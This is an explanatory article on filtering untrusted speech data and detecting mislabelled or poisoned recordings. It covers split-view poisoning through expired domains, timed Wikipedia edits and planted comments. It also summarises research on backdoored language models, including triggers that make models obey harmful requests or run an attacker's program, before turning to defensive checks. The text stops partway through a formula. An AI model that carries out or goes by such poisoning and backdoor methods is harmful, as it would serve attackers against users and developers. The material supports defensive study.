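# Detecting Deliberately Mislabelled Audio and Filtering Untrusted Data

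## What an identity label is and how it comes to be wrong

Speaker recognition software works out whose voice is on a recording. It learns from large collections of speech in which every recording has an identity label, which is a name or speaker number for the person talking. Developers get much of this speech from outside sources, such as video sites, volunteers, paid annotators and other companies, and some of the labels that come with it are wrong. A label may be wrong by accident or because someone wants to change what a model learns, and a filter for untrusted data has to deal with both.

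### One misfiled recording

Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018), in *VoxCeleb2*, described a public dataset of the same name, with 1,128,246 short clips of speech by 6,112 celebrities, all from YouTube. Vestman, Soomro and colleagues (2018), in *Who Do I Sound Like?*, used it for a demonstration that matches a visitor's voice to a famous one, and noticed a few wrong labels. One confused Tarja Halonen, a former president of Finland, with the American talk-show host Conan O'Brien. They do not say which name the clip carried, so suppose for this example that the voice is Halonen's and the label is O'Brien's.

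Such an error can arise without anyone being careless, because software attached the names. It searched YouTube for each celebrity's name plus the word "interview" and downloaded the top 100 videos. A face recognition network picked out the parts where that person's face was on screen. Another network compared mouth movements with the soundtrack to confirm that the visible face was the one talking. No step compared the voice with the name. If the face network mistakes Halonen for O'Brien, the clip passes the mouth test because she is talking, and her voice enters the dataset under his name. Chung and colleagues used looser thresholds than in their earlier dataset, VoxCeleb1, because they meant VoxCeleb2 mainly for training and wanted to discard fewer videos. They inspected a significant part of it by hand and found very few label errors.

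In the main stage of Chung and colleagues' training, the network receives clips in pairs. Training moves the network's outputs closer together if the two clips share a label, and further apart, up to a set margin, if they don't. The misfiled clip of Halonen is therefore moved towards O'Brien's clips and away from Halonen's correctly labelled ones. Chung and colleagues sought out difficult pairs with different labels to speed up learning, but they didn't seek out difficult pairs with the same label, since too many of those could be label errors.

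One mislabelled clip among a million is unlikely to matter. *Robust Training for Speaker Verification against Noisy Labels* (2022) cites evidence that neural networks fit correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones, which also limits the harm. Wrong labels become a problem when there are many of them or when they are all wrong in the same way.

### Where identity labels matter

A speaker recognition system depends on labels outside training too. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes two further stages, enrolment and recognition. At enrolment, a customer (of a bank, say) records some samples, and the system turns them into a stored voiceprint. At recognition, the system compares a new recording with that voiceprint. A false label has a much larger effect at enrolment than in training. The survey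 puts the usual number of enrolment samples at one to three, so a single sample from the wrong person could make up a third of the voiceprint, or all of it.

Voice synthesis models also learn from labelled speech, and a wrong label teaches the model to give one person another's voice. The labelling can be indirect. *PromptTTSD* (2026) builds spoken dialogues from fiction, using a language model to identify each line's speaker from the text. If the text does not make the speaker clear, software assigns the line to the nearby speaker with the most similar voice, or drops the line if no voice is similar enough. A further pass handles labels that are not unique names, such as "the guard", which could refer to two characters with different voices.

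Transcripts also need labels to show who said what. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (2025) describes a common failure in which a speaker moves relative to the microphone, the sound changes, and the software starts a new label as if a new person were speaking. The software then assigns long passages to the wrong speaker. The paper's remedy is to have a language model read the whole conversation and merge the labels that belong to one person, such as the patient in a medical interview.

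### Comparing voices with numbers

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording, in such a way that recordings of one voice lie close together. The network of Chung and colleagues produces 512 numbers per clip. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1 and depends only on how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction:

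$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths. (Some papers use cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.)

In a simplified example where each embedding has two numbers, two genuine O'Brien clips have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The misfiled Halonen clip has the embedding (-0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0 to the first O'Brien clip and 0.28 to the second.

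With many clips per person, it is easier to compare each clip with the centroid, the average of all embeddings with the same identity label. The centroid of the two genuine clips is (0.7, 0.7), but until the mislabelled clip is identified, the software has to average all three.

| Clip under O'Brien's name | Embedding | Similarity to centroid of the two genuine clips | Similarity to centroid of all three |
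|---|---|---|---|
| First genuine clip | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Second genuine clip | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Misfiled clip | (-0.6, 0.8) | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The misfiled clip still scores lowest, but it shifts the centroid towards itself, so the gap between its score and the others is much smaller. Leaving each clip out of the centroid used to score it avoids this when only one clip is wrong, but helps much less when several clips come from the same wrong voice.

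Real scores are also less clear-cut than these. *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing* (2025) compared radio recordings of the same speakers and found a mean similarity of 0.71 when both recordings were in one language and 0.53 when the languages differed. A true match can therefore score well below 1, and a low score does not prove that a name is wrong. However, the paper attributes one small cluster of low same-language scores to misidentified speakers that its own filtering had missed. Scores from different networks are also not directly comparable, and *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) notes that exact values can depend on how the software extracts the embeddings.

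### Identification, verification and error rates

Speaker identification determines which of N known people is talking, while verification checks whether the speaker is one named person. Vestman and colleagues demonstrated identification with a system that chose from 7,363 celebrities. On 60 new clips of six public figures, it ranked the right name first 93% of the time. It also returned a list of celebrities for every visitor, although the visitors were not among the 7,363, because "closed-set" identification always chooses from the known people. Open-set identification can also answer "none of these".

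Checking an identity label is a verification task. It requires a trusted reference recording, whose speaker has been established independently of the data under test, and a threshold score above which the software accepts a match. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting voices from cloning, describes one way to choose the threshold. A tester scores many pairs of recordings, some from the same speaker and some from different speakers, then calculates how often the system would reject a true match and how often it would accept a false one at each possible threshold. The operating point is the threshold at which these two error rates are equal, and their shared value is called the equal error rate.

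This figure has fallen considerably. On the original VoxCeleb1 test, *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) gives 8.8% for an older statistical method and 0.8% for a later neural network called ECAPA-TDNN. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) reports 0.12% on the same test, and 0.55% on a harder one that pairs speakers of the same nationality and gender. Nobody in either test was trying to fool the system. The first test has 37,720 pairs, half of them true matches, so 0.12% comes to about 23 mistakes of each kind, but the same rate of false rejection across all of VoxCeleb2 would mean losing about 1,350 good clips.

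Two other measures describe the filter as a whole. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that are misfiled, and recall is the share of misfiled recordings that the filter flags. If a filter flags 100 recordings and 80 are misfiled, its precision is 80%. If the dataset held 160 misfiled recordings in total, the filter's recall is 50%.

### Honest error

Honest errors can come from faulty scraping, which could turn Halonen into O'Brien, and from shared accounts, which may lead a volunteer project such as Common Voice to file two voices under one speaker number. Annotators also make mistakes when they are tired or careless. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistency Ranking-based Noisy Label Detection for High-quality Data*, also mention cheats on crowdsourcing platforms. An annotator who clicks at random to get paid is dishonest but doesn't care what the model learns, and the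 resulting labels look much like careless ones.

Label errors also differ in whether the true speaker has an entry elsewhere in the dataset. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) drew this distinction for images, and it applies to voices too. If Halonen has her own entry, filing her clip under O'Brien is a closed-set error, and a filter could in principle move the clip to her entry. If the voice belongs to an interviewer who has no entry, the error is open-set, and the dataset has no correct label for the clip.

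Yuan and colleagues trained small speaker networks on VoxCeleb2 after corrupting a random part of it, either by swapping labels within the dataset (closed-set error) or by replacing clips with speech from people outside it (open-set error). With a standard training method, 20% closed-set error raised the equal error rate from 9.56% to 13.09%, and 20% open-set error raised it to 25.96%. With a method designed to tolerate bad labels, the rate rose from 7.33% to 8.56% for closed-set error and 8.55% for open-set error. They conclude that open-set error does more harm, which fits most of their results, but the training method evidently matters at least as much. They also cite an earlier experiment on VoxCeleb2 that found only slight harm from heavy closed-set error.

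### Deliberate mislabelling and data poisoning

Deliberate mislabelling is one form of data poisoning, which NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Kamel and colleagues distinguish dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker submits recordings under a false label, such as speaker A's voice under speaker B's name, from clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the recording but keeps the true label. WaveFuzz, a clean-label attack that they review, changes the acoustic features that a speech model uses while the clip sounds the same to a listener. Checking the voice against the name may not detect this attack, because the name is correct. However, WaveFuzz needed to alter at least 10% of the training data, which is a lot for an outsider to control.

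A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns from poisoned data, and the trigger is the input feature that activates it. Suppose an attacker adds the same faint keyboard click to recordings of many people and labels them all as one bank customer. The model may learn to treat the click as a sign of that customer. It still works normally on recordings without the click, so ordinary tests show no problem. Researchers have also used emotional tone as a trigger. Kamel and colleagues report an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen output) of up to 98.9% for one such attack, with 5% to 10% of the training data poisoned.

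All of these attacks change the model or the records it relies on. Other attacks only submit hostile audio to a model that is already trained. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice to a bank's phone line may get into an account, but the call doesn't change the model, and if the system rejects the call, the attempt is over. The same recording in a training set can affect every later decision. NIST therefore separates training-time from deployment-time attacks. Attacks on enrolment fall between the two, because a false sample corrupts the stored voiceprint but doesn't change the model. Some systems also update the voiceprint after each successful call, so a fraudulent call that the system accepts can alter the voiceprint used to check later calls.

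### Scattered errors and chosen ones

Yuan and colleagues simulate honest error by giving every clip the same chance of a wrong label. The training portion of VoxCeleb2 has 1,092,009 clips of 5,994 people, or about 182 each. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, each name would have about 180 correct clips and two wrong ones, nearly always from two different people. An attacker who added 182 clips of one other voice to a single name would increase the size of the dataset by less than 0.02%, but half of the clips under that name would be mislabelled and its centroid would lie midway between the two voices.

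Kamel and colleagues write the attacker's problem as an optimisation:

$$\max_{D_p}\ A(\theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p|\le \varepsilon\,|D_c|$$

Here D_c is the clean data, D_p is the planted data, θ* is the model trained on both, and A is a measure of how far that model does what the attacker wants. The planted data can be at most a fraction ε of the size of the clean data. An attacker's wrong labels cluster where they do the most damage. Honest error has no such formula, because nobody is maximising anything. Honest mistakes can still cluster, as when a face network keeps confusing the same two people or a family shares an account, but where they cluster depends on which tool or habit failed.

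Honest errors also don't change in response to the filter, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the filter and designs data to pass it. Published methods often include their settings. *PromptTTSD*, for instance, rechecks a label when a rival speaker's similarity score reaches 0.5. Someone who knows this threshold and has a similar embedding network can score false recordings in advance and submit only the ones that pass.

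## Tracing where outside data came from and who could have changed it

Testing false recordings in advance doesn't help an attacker hide where they came from, so the defender checks the origin of recordings before comparing voices. The defender lists every route by which outside data reaches the model and notes who could have changed the recording or its identity label, and until when.

### Routes by which data enters

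A recording and its label often come from different people. When Chung and colleagues built VoxCeleb2, YouTube uploaders controlled the sound, while the researchers' software attached the names. On a volunteer project, though, one contributor can supply both the voice and the speaker number.

| Route | Who can change the recording | Who can change the identity label |
|---|---|---|
| Web scraping | The owner of the site or account, and visitors who can post there | The same people, if software takes names from the page; otherwise whoever runs the labelling software |
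| Crowdsourcing | The contributor | The contributor, and any annotator who reviews the clip |
| Bought datasets | The seller and the seller's suppliers | The seller and the seller's suppliers |
| Customer enrolment | The person speaking, who may be an impostor | Staff or software that link the recording to an account |
| User feedback | The user, who chooses what to say | The user, by confirming or correcting the system's answer |
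| Fine-tuning sets | Contractors who record or collect the speech | Contractors who annotate it |
| Documents retrieved in use | The author, and anyone who can edit the document | The same people, through the title or caption |

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to prepare it for a particular job. Because the dataset is smaller, each contractor supplies a larger share of it.

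Retrieved documents don't change the model at all. Some systems search a collection of documents or transcripts while they answer a question, and a planted document can then change the answer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites one called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. (Recordings can also carry hidden instructions to a model that is already in use, which a later section covers.)

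Every row should also list the people who can write to the developer's own storage, because an employee or an intruder can swap two labels after the data has passed every check on arrival.

### Datasets that store addresses

Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and every user downloads the files separately. Maintainers share addresses instead of files to avoid storage costs and trouble over privacy and copyright. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the file at an address can change between the day the maintainer lists it and the day a user downloads it. Split-view poisoning is their name for an attack that uses this gap.

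The simplest way to carry out the attack is to buy an expired domain. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and serve new files from the old addresses. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. Three of the datasets contain faces labelled with people's names, so they closely resemble a speech dataset with identity labels.

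| Dataset | Year | Label | Files on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | Person's name | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | Person's name | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | Person's name | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | Caption | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | Caption | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

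Older lists generally have more dead domains. A new list is not safe either, because domains can expire while it is being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Some attacks need fewer. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model assigned a chosen picture to the wrong category they had intended.

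Someone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the audio there without changing the label in the dataset's list. If the labels identify speakers, a recording of a different person makes the label false. Suppose a speech dataset lists a clip of Conan O'Brien on a fan site whose domain has lapsed. The new owner can put another voice at the same address, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards will get that voice labelled as O'Brien's. Lists of YouTube videos are less exposed to this attack, because nobody can buy the address of a deleted video.

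Carlini and colleagues also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but they found no evidence that anyone had done so. In the CC-3M dataset, only one domain had both changed owners and begun to serve different pictures, and its new owner was only showing advertisements.

### Edits and comments on other people's pages

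An attacker can also alter a page without owning it. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its articles twice a month, and many developers train on these copies instead of the live site. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the copy is made stays in that copy permanently. The copying software works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and edit it shortly before. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such timed edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expect that account bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

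Comment sections offer a wider opening. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would survive all the way into a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies many training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the archived copies they replaced real comments with planted text, then ran the software that developers use to extract and filter text. The extraction step kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance of inclusion for a page chosen at random:

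$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting software could do. The true number may be higher, since some sites block such software and Graf and colleagues did not test live sites. The filters removed planted comments only slightly more often than ordinary ones, which passed 7.2% of the time. Attackers could not plant text through advertisements, because the content of advertisements does not appear in the text that the usual crawlers save.

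People outside research now try to poison training data too. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of opposition to AI, identified 151 data-poisoning actions and 64 that involve traps for web crawlers. Most of these actions concern tools that generate text or code. One tool, Poison Fountain, appeared in December 2025 and targets language models. The discussion threads in the study included 11 claims that the output of such tools gets past the filters on training data and 16 predictions that the filters would remove it.

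### The 250-document study

The amount of data an attacker has to plant matters as much as how it gets in. Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models train on more data than small ones, so the same percentage meant planting more documents, which made large models look harder to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of planted documents really has to grow with the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

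They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set at random positions. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

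The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

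The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Although the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, it was no harder to poison. Anthropic's charts for 250 documents show the weakest effect in the smallest model.

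Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, but that there is less research on how easily an attacker could become one of those contractors.

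Souly and colleagues don't know whether the pattern continues in models with more than 13 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. Producing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours, and earlier work found it harder to teach a model to write insecure code or ignore its safety training. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors in models trained from scratch survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting a page into the training data at all, since someone who can guarantee one page could make it longer.

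All of these models process text, so 250 can't be taken as a threshold for recordings. The attacks on speech systems in the previous section poisoned 5% to 10% of the training data, and none of the experiments here shows whether a fixed number of clips would be enough to attack a speech system.

### More harmful backdoors

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two of the open questions, harmful behaviour and later training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built models that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made a model issue a command to download and run whatever program the attacker had put online. They poisoned only the first stage of training, on 100 billion tokens of web text, and kept every later stage clean.

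When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the backdoor survived. In the largest model (4 billion parameters), a trigger that occurs naturally, a folder name containing the word "anthropic", produced the command on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 10.5% for a rare string of symbols. These figures count a request if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate per attempt is lower. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary requests, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

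However, 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on just 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger result with a tenth as many documents, but their backdoor only produced gibberish. A harmful backdoor that has to survive training on clean data evidently needs many more planted documents than a simple one, at least at these sizes.

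It is less clear whether larger models are more or less at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with each increase in model size, from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison, comments that favour one brand over another. At the highest dose, the comments shifted their largest model's preferences by 19 percentage points and their smallest model's by 18.6. After clean fine-tuning, 2.6 points of that shift remained in the largest model and 7.4 in the smallest. Their models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and a slight preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a trigger. Both experiments used models much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

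### What random inspection finds

A small, fixed number of planted documents is a serious problem for a filter that relies on spot checks. Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, 250 of them planted, and a team inspects 10,000 chosen at random. Each planted document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$P=1-\left(1-\frac{10{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000}\right)^{250}\approx 0.025$$

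or about 2.5%, even if the team recognises every planted document it reads. The team would have to inspect about 277,000 documents for an even chance, and 1.2 million for a 95% chance. If the dataset grew to a billion documents, the original sample of 10,000 would have a 0.25% chance.

An attack that needs 0.1% of the data is much easier to catch this way. It would require 100,000 planted documents in the same dataset, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them. The chance that the sample contains none is below 1 in 20,000.

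Finding one planted document also leaves 249 in place. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few for the attack to work, so a filter would have to remove at least 150 of the 250. A team picking documents at random would have to read about 60 million to find that many. An attacker who expects a filter with 90% recall can plant 2,500 documents, which would leave 250 after filtering. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) warns that simple rules miss many bad documents, so they won't provide it. Hu and colleagues' poison was ordinary prose, such as a note about a software repair, with no odd formatting for a rule to catch.

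Speech datasets are smaller, so a random sample is more likely to include an attacker's clips. If an attacker added 182 clips of another voice under one name in VoxCeleb2, a random sample of 10,000 clips would include at least one of them about 81% of the time. But it would include fewer than two on average, and the listener would have to know the named person's voice well enough to notice that the clip was mislabelled.

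Finding one mislabelled file is much more useful when the dataset records where each file came from, because the team can set aside everything from the same website, account or seller and examine that first.

### What each control proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the maintainer publishes a hash for every file on the list, users can discard any download that doesn't match. This stops split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed the hashes before the attack. A match shows only that the file is the one the maintainer had, so a file that already had Halonen's voice under O'Brien's name when it was hashed will still match.

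Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of CC-3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018, with the versions online in 2023. Of the originals, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Most of the rest had presumably just been resized or converted to another format. Audio files also fail the check whenever a site re-encodes them. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more files, but an attacker can design a poisoned file to match the original's hash.

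A published hash is useful only if it covers the right data and someone checks it. LAION-5B came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which can't show whether an image has changed. PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes of the images, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. After the researchers warned the maintainers, image hashes were published for six datasets, and the researchers added a checking option to the most widely used download tool.

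A supplier can add a digital signature to a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. The signature doesn't show that the label is true, because a supplier can sign a mislabelled recording, by mistake or on purpose, and the signature will still be valid. A signature made with a stolen key will also be valid. Signatures do give the defender someone to hold responsible and a way to find everything else that the same supplier signed.

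Provenance metadata records a file's history, such as which device made a recording and who edited it. Content credentials are signed provenance metadata attached to the file. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends content credentials but warns that they can't establish whether the content is true. A credential might show which phone made a recording and on what day, but it would not show who was speaking or whether the phone was recording a loudspeaker.

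The same guidance recommends a signed log that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. If a developer trims a clip or changes a label, they add the new version as a separate entry, and the old one stays. Before each training run, software checks the log's certificate, and the developer stops the run if the check fails. The log would expose an employee who swapped two labels in storage, but it can't correct a label that was already false when it arrived.

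Recordings can be grouped by the account that contributed them. If one account had supplied all 182 false clips in the VoxCeleb2 example, they would stand out in a count by contributor. An attacker can spread the clips over many accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to create each one. Many websites let people post without an account. In tests by Graf and colleagues, the publishing software WordPress accepted anonymous comments with its default settings, and it ran 85% of the pages with comments that they found. They suggest that developers give less weight to pages with open comment forms, or remove comments before training.

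Delay gives reviewers time to find bad data before it enters the dataset. Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia hold each copy of its articles for a period and apply trusted editors' corrections in the meantime. They estimate that, of the vandalism editors eventually catch, about 50% is undone within five minutes and 90% within a day. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, because attackers couldn't predict when to make an edit. Unlike Wikipedia, a collection of voice recordings usually has no one looking for bad data, and holding clips for a week achieves nothing unless someone checks them. Delay also works poorly against changes that a reviewer can't see or hear.

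Raw web crawls are the hardest case, because no trusted original exists to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many different sites. A speech developer could require several independent sites to name the same speaker for a recording. An attacker would then have to alter all of those sites, but the rule would exclude most recordings of people who aren't famous.

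### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to manage the sourcing and labelling of training data, and to make the data as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires protection against cyberattacks, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article sets a numerical limit on wrong labels or prescribes a particular filter.

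These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The first group includes remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people by voice without them taking part. It excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a bank's voice check would normally fall outside it.

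In the United States, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives developers and security staff a shared vocabulary for poisoning and other attacks. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance.

*AI Data Security* is more practical, and its main advice on web data closely follows Carlini and colleagues. Maintainers should publish hashes and periodically download their own lists again to check for changes. Buyers should consider asking sellers to certify that a dataset contains no data known to be compromised. An organisation that lacks the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it for now. NSA and its partners accept that filtering at this scale is a best-effort task and don't prescribe an exact method.

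The May 2025 guidance suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few of them, but a later result undermines this advice. Five months after the guidance, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked about as well in a training set of 260 billion tokens as in one a small fraction of that size. Extra clean data may still help against other attacks, and clean training after the poisoned stage did weaken one of their backdoors, but adding clean data is not a substitute for finding the planted examples.

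## Checking a recording against trusted recordings of the person named

The most direct way to find a planted clip of the wrong voice is to compare it with a trusted recording of the person named. If a clip is labelled as Conan O'Brien, for example, the developer uses software to compare the voice with a trusted recording of O'Brien and keeps the clip only if the voices match. The method needs a trusted recording of every person named in the dataset, so it suits bank customers, hired voice actors and celebrities better than anonymous volunteers.

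### Choosing the references

A trusted reference has to reach the developer by a different route from the data being tested. A bank can record a customer in a branch after staff check the customer's passport. A developer who needs O'Brien's voice can ask the company that broadcast his show for a recording. Another clip labelled with his name on the same website is a poor reference, because whoever mislabelled the first clip may have mislabelled that one too.

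A few seconds of speech is rarely enough for this check. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recognises known people in recordings of meetings and stores 12 to 60 seconds of speech for each. The system cuts both the stored speech and the speech being checked into four-second windows that start 1.5 seconds apart, computes an embedding for each window, and uses all the windows to score a match. A cough or a slammed door in one window then has little effect on the result.

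The references should also come from several occasions. Heo and colleagues found that two recordings score higher if they come from the same session or a similar one, because embeddings reflect the recording equipment as well as the voice. If the only reference for O'Brien came from a television studio, a recording of another guest in that studio might score too high against it, and a phone recording of O'Brien might score too low.

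### Preparing and scoring the clip

Software first cuts out the silence. If several people talk in the recording, diarization software divides it into stretches with one speaker each, so that each embedding is computed from a single voice. O'Brien's clips are often interviews, and scoring each stretch separately lets the developer keep his questions and discard the guest's answers.

A neural network then turns each stretch and each reference into an embedding, and the software calculates their cosine similarity. The developer should choose a network whose training data the attacker could not have tampered with. If the attacker from the first section, who used a keyboard click, had planted recordings there, the checker might match any voice to the targeted bank customer whenever the click was present, and so approve the attacker's mislabelled clips. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't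 retrain the checker on recordings that only the checker has approved.

Few developers can meet this standard in full, because the strongest public networks are trained on scraped video. ResNet-293, which researchers used to clean Common Voice, was trained on VoxCeleb2 and the larger VoxBlink2 collection, both from YouTube. A developer can at least use a version trained before the suspect data appeared, which rules out poisoning by that data.

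### Normalising and calibrating the score

Some voices score fairly high against everybody. Score normalisation corrects for this by comparing the reference with a set of strangers, called a cohort:

$$s'=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here s is the similarity between the clip and the reference, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference's similarities to the strangers. If O'Brien's reference has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a clip with a similarity of 0.40 has a normalised score of 3. For someone whose reference has a mean of 0.25 and the same standard deviation, a similarity of 0.40 gives a normalised score of 1.5.

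The choice of strangers for the normalisation cohort matters greatly. Heo and colleagues measured how often their system gave known people the right name, with the threshold set to accept 1% of speech from unknown people. On real meetings, it succeeded 81.6% of the time without normalisation and about 85% with a cohort of 2,170 short clips from an outside collection. When they used the other people in the system as the cohort, the success rate fell to between 42% and 48% with three standard versions of normalisation. Many of those people had given their reference speech in the same meeting, so their references resembled one another. Normalisation treated this shared sound as a property of their voices and lowered all their later scores. On artificial meetings built from audiobooks, neither cohort helped. A developer should therefore take the cohort from outside the data under test and measure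 whether it improves results. Using outside recordings also keeps an attacker from adding voices to the cohort.

Calibration then converts the score into a measure of evidence, using pairs of recordings for which the developer knows the answer. The simplest version is

$$\ell = a\,s' + b$$

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the values of a and b that make ℓ the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among pairs of recordings from one speaker than among pairs from two different speakers. An ℓ of 0 favours neither explanation. An ℓ of -2.3 means the score is ten times more common among pairs from different speakers.

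This step doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't lower the equal error rate. In the *AMECxSV* tests on recordings of multilingual volunteers (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026), the rate stayed at 3.60%, but the error in the likelihood ratios fell from 0.90 to 0.14. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always answering "no evidence either way".

Calibration can also use information about the recordings, which can lower the equal error rate. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a system that adds the length and noise level of both recordings and the size of their embeddings. Li and Lee (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification*, measured the gain from each step on the harder of the two VoxCeleb1 tests from the first section. Cosine similarity alone gave an equal error rate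 of 1.98%. Normalisation lowered it to 1.81%, and calibration with similar extra information lowered it to 1.69%. Estimating the uncertainty of each embedding and allowing for it at every step lowered it to 1.63%.

### Setting the threshold

With a calibrated score, the developer can calculate a threshold instead of guessing one:

$$\tau=\ln\!\left(C\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}\right)$$

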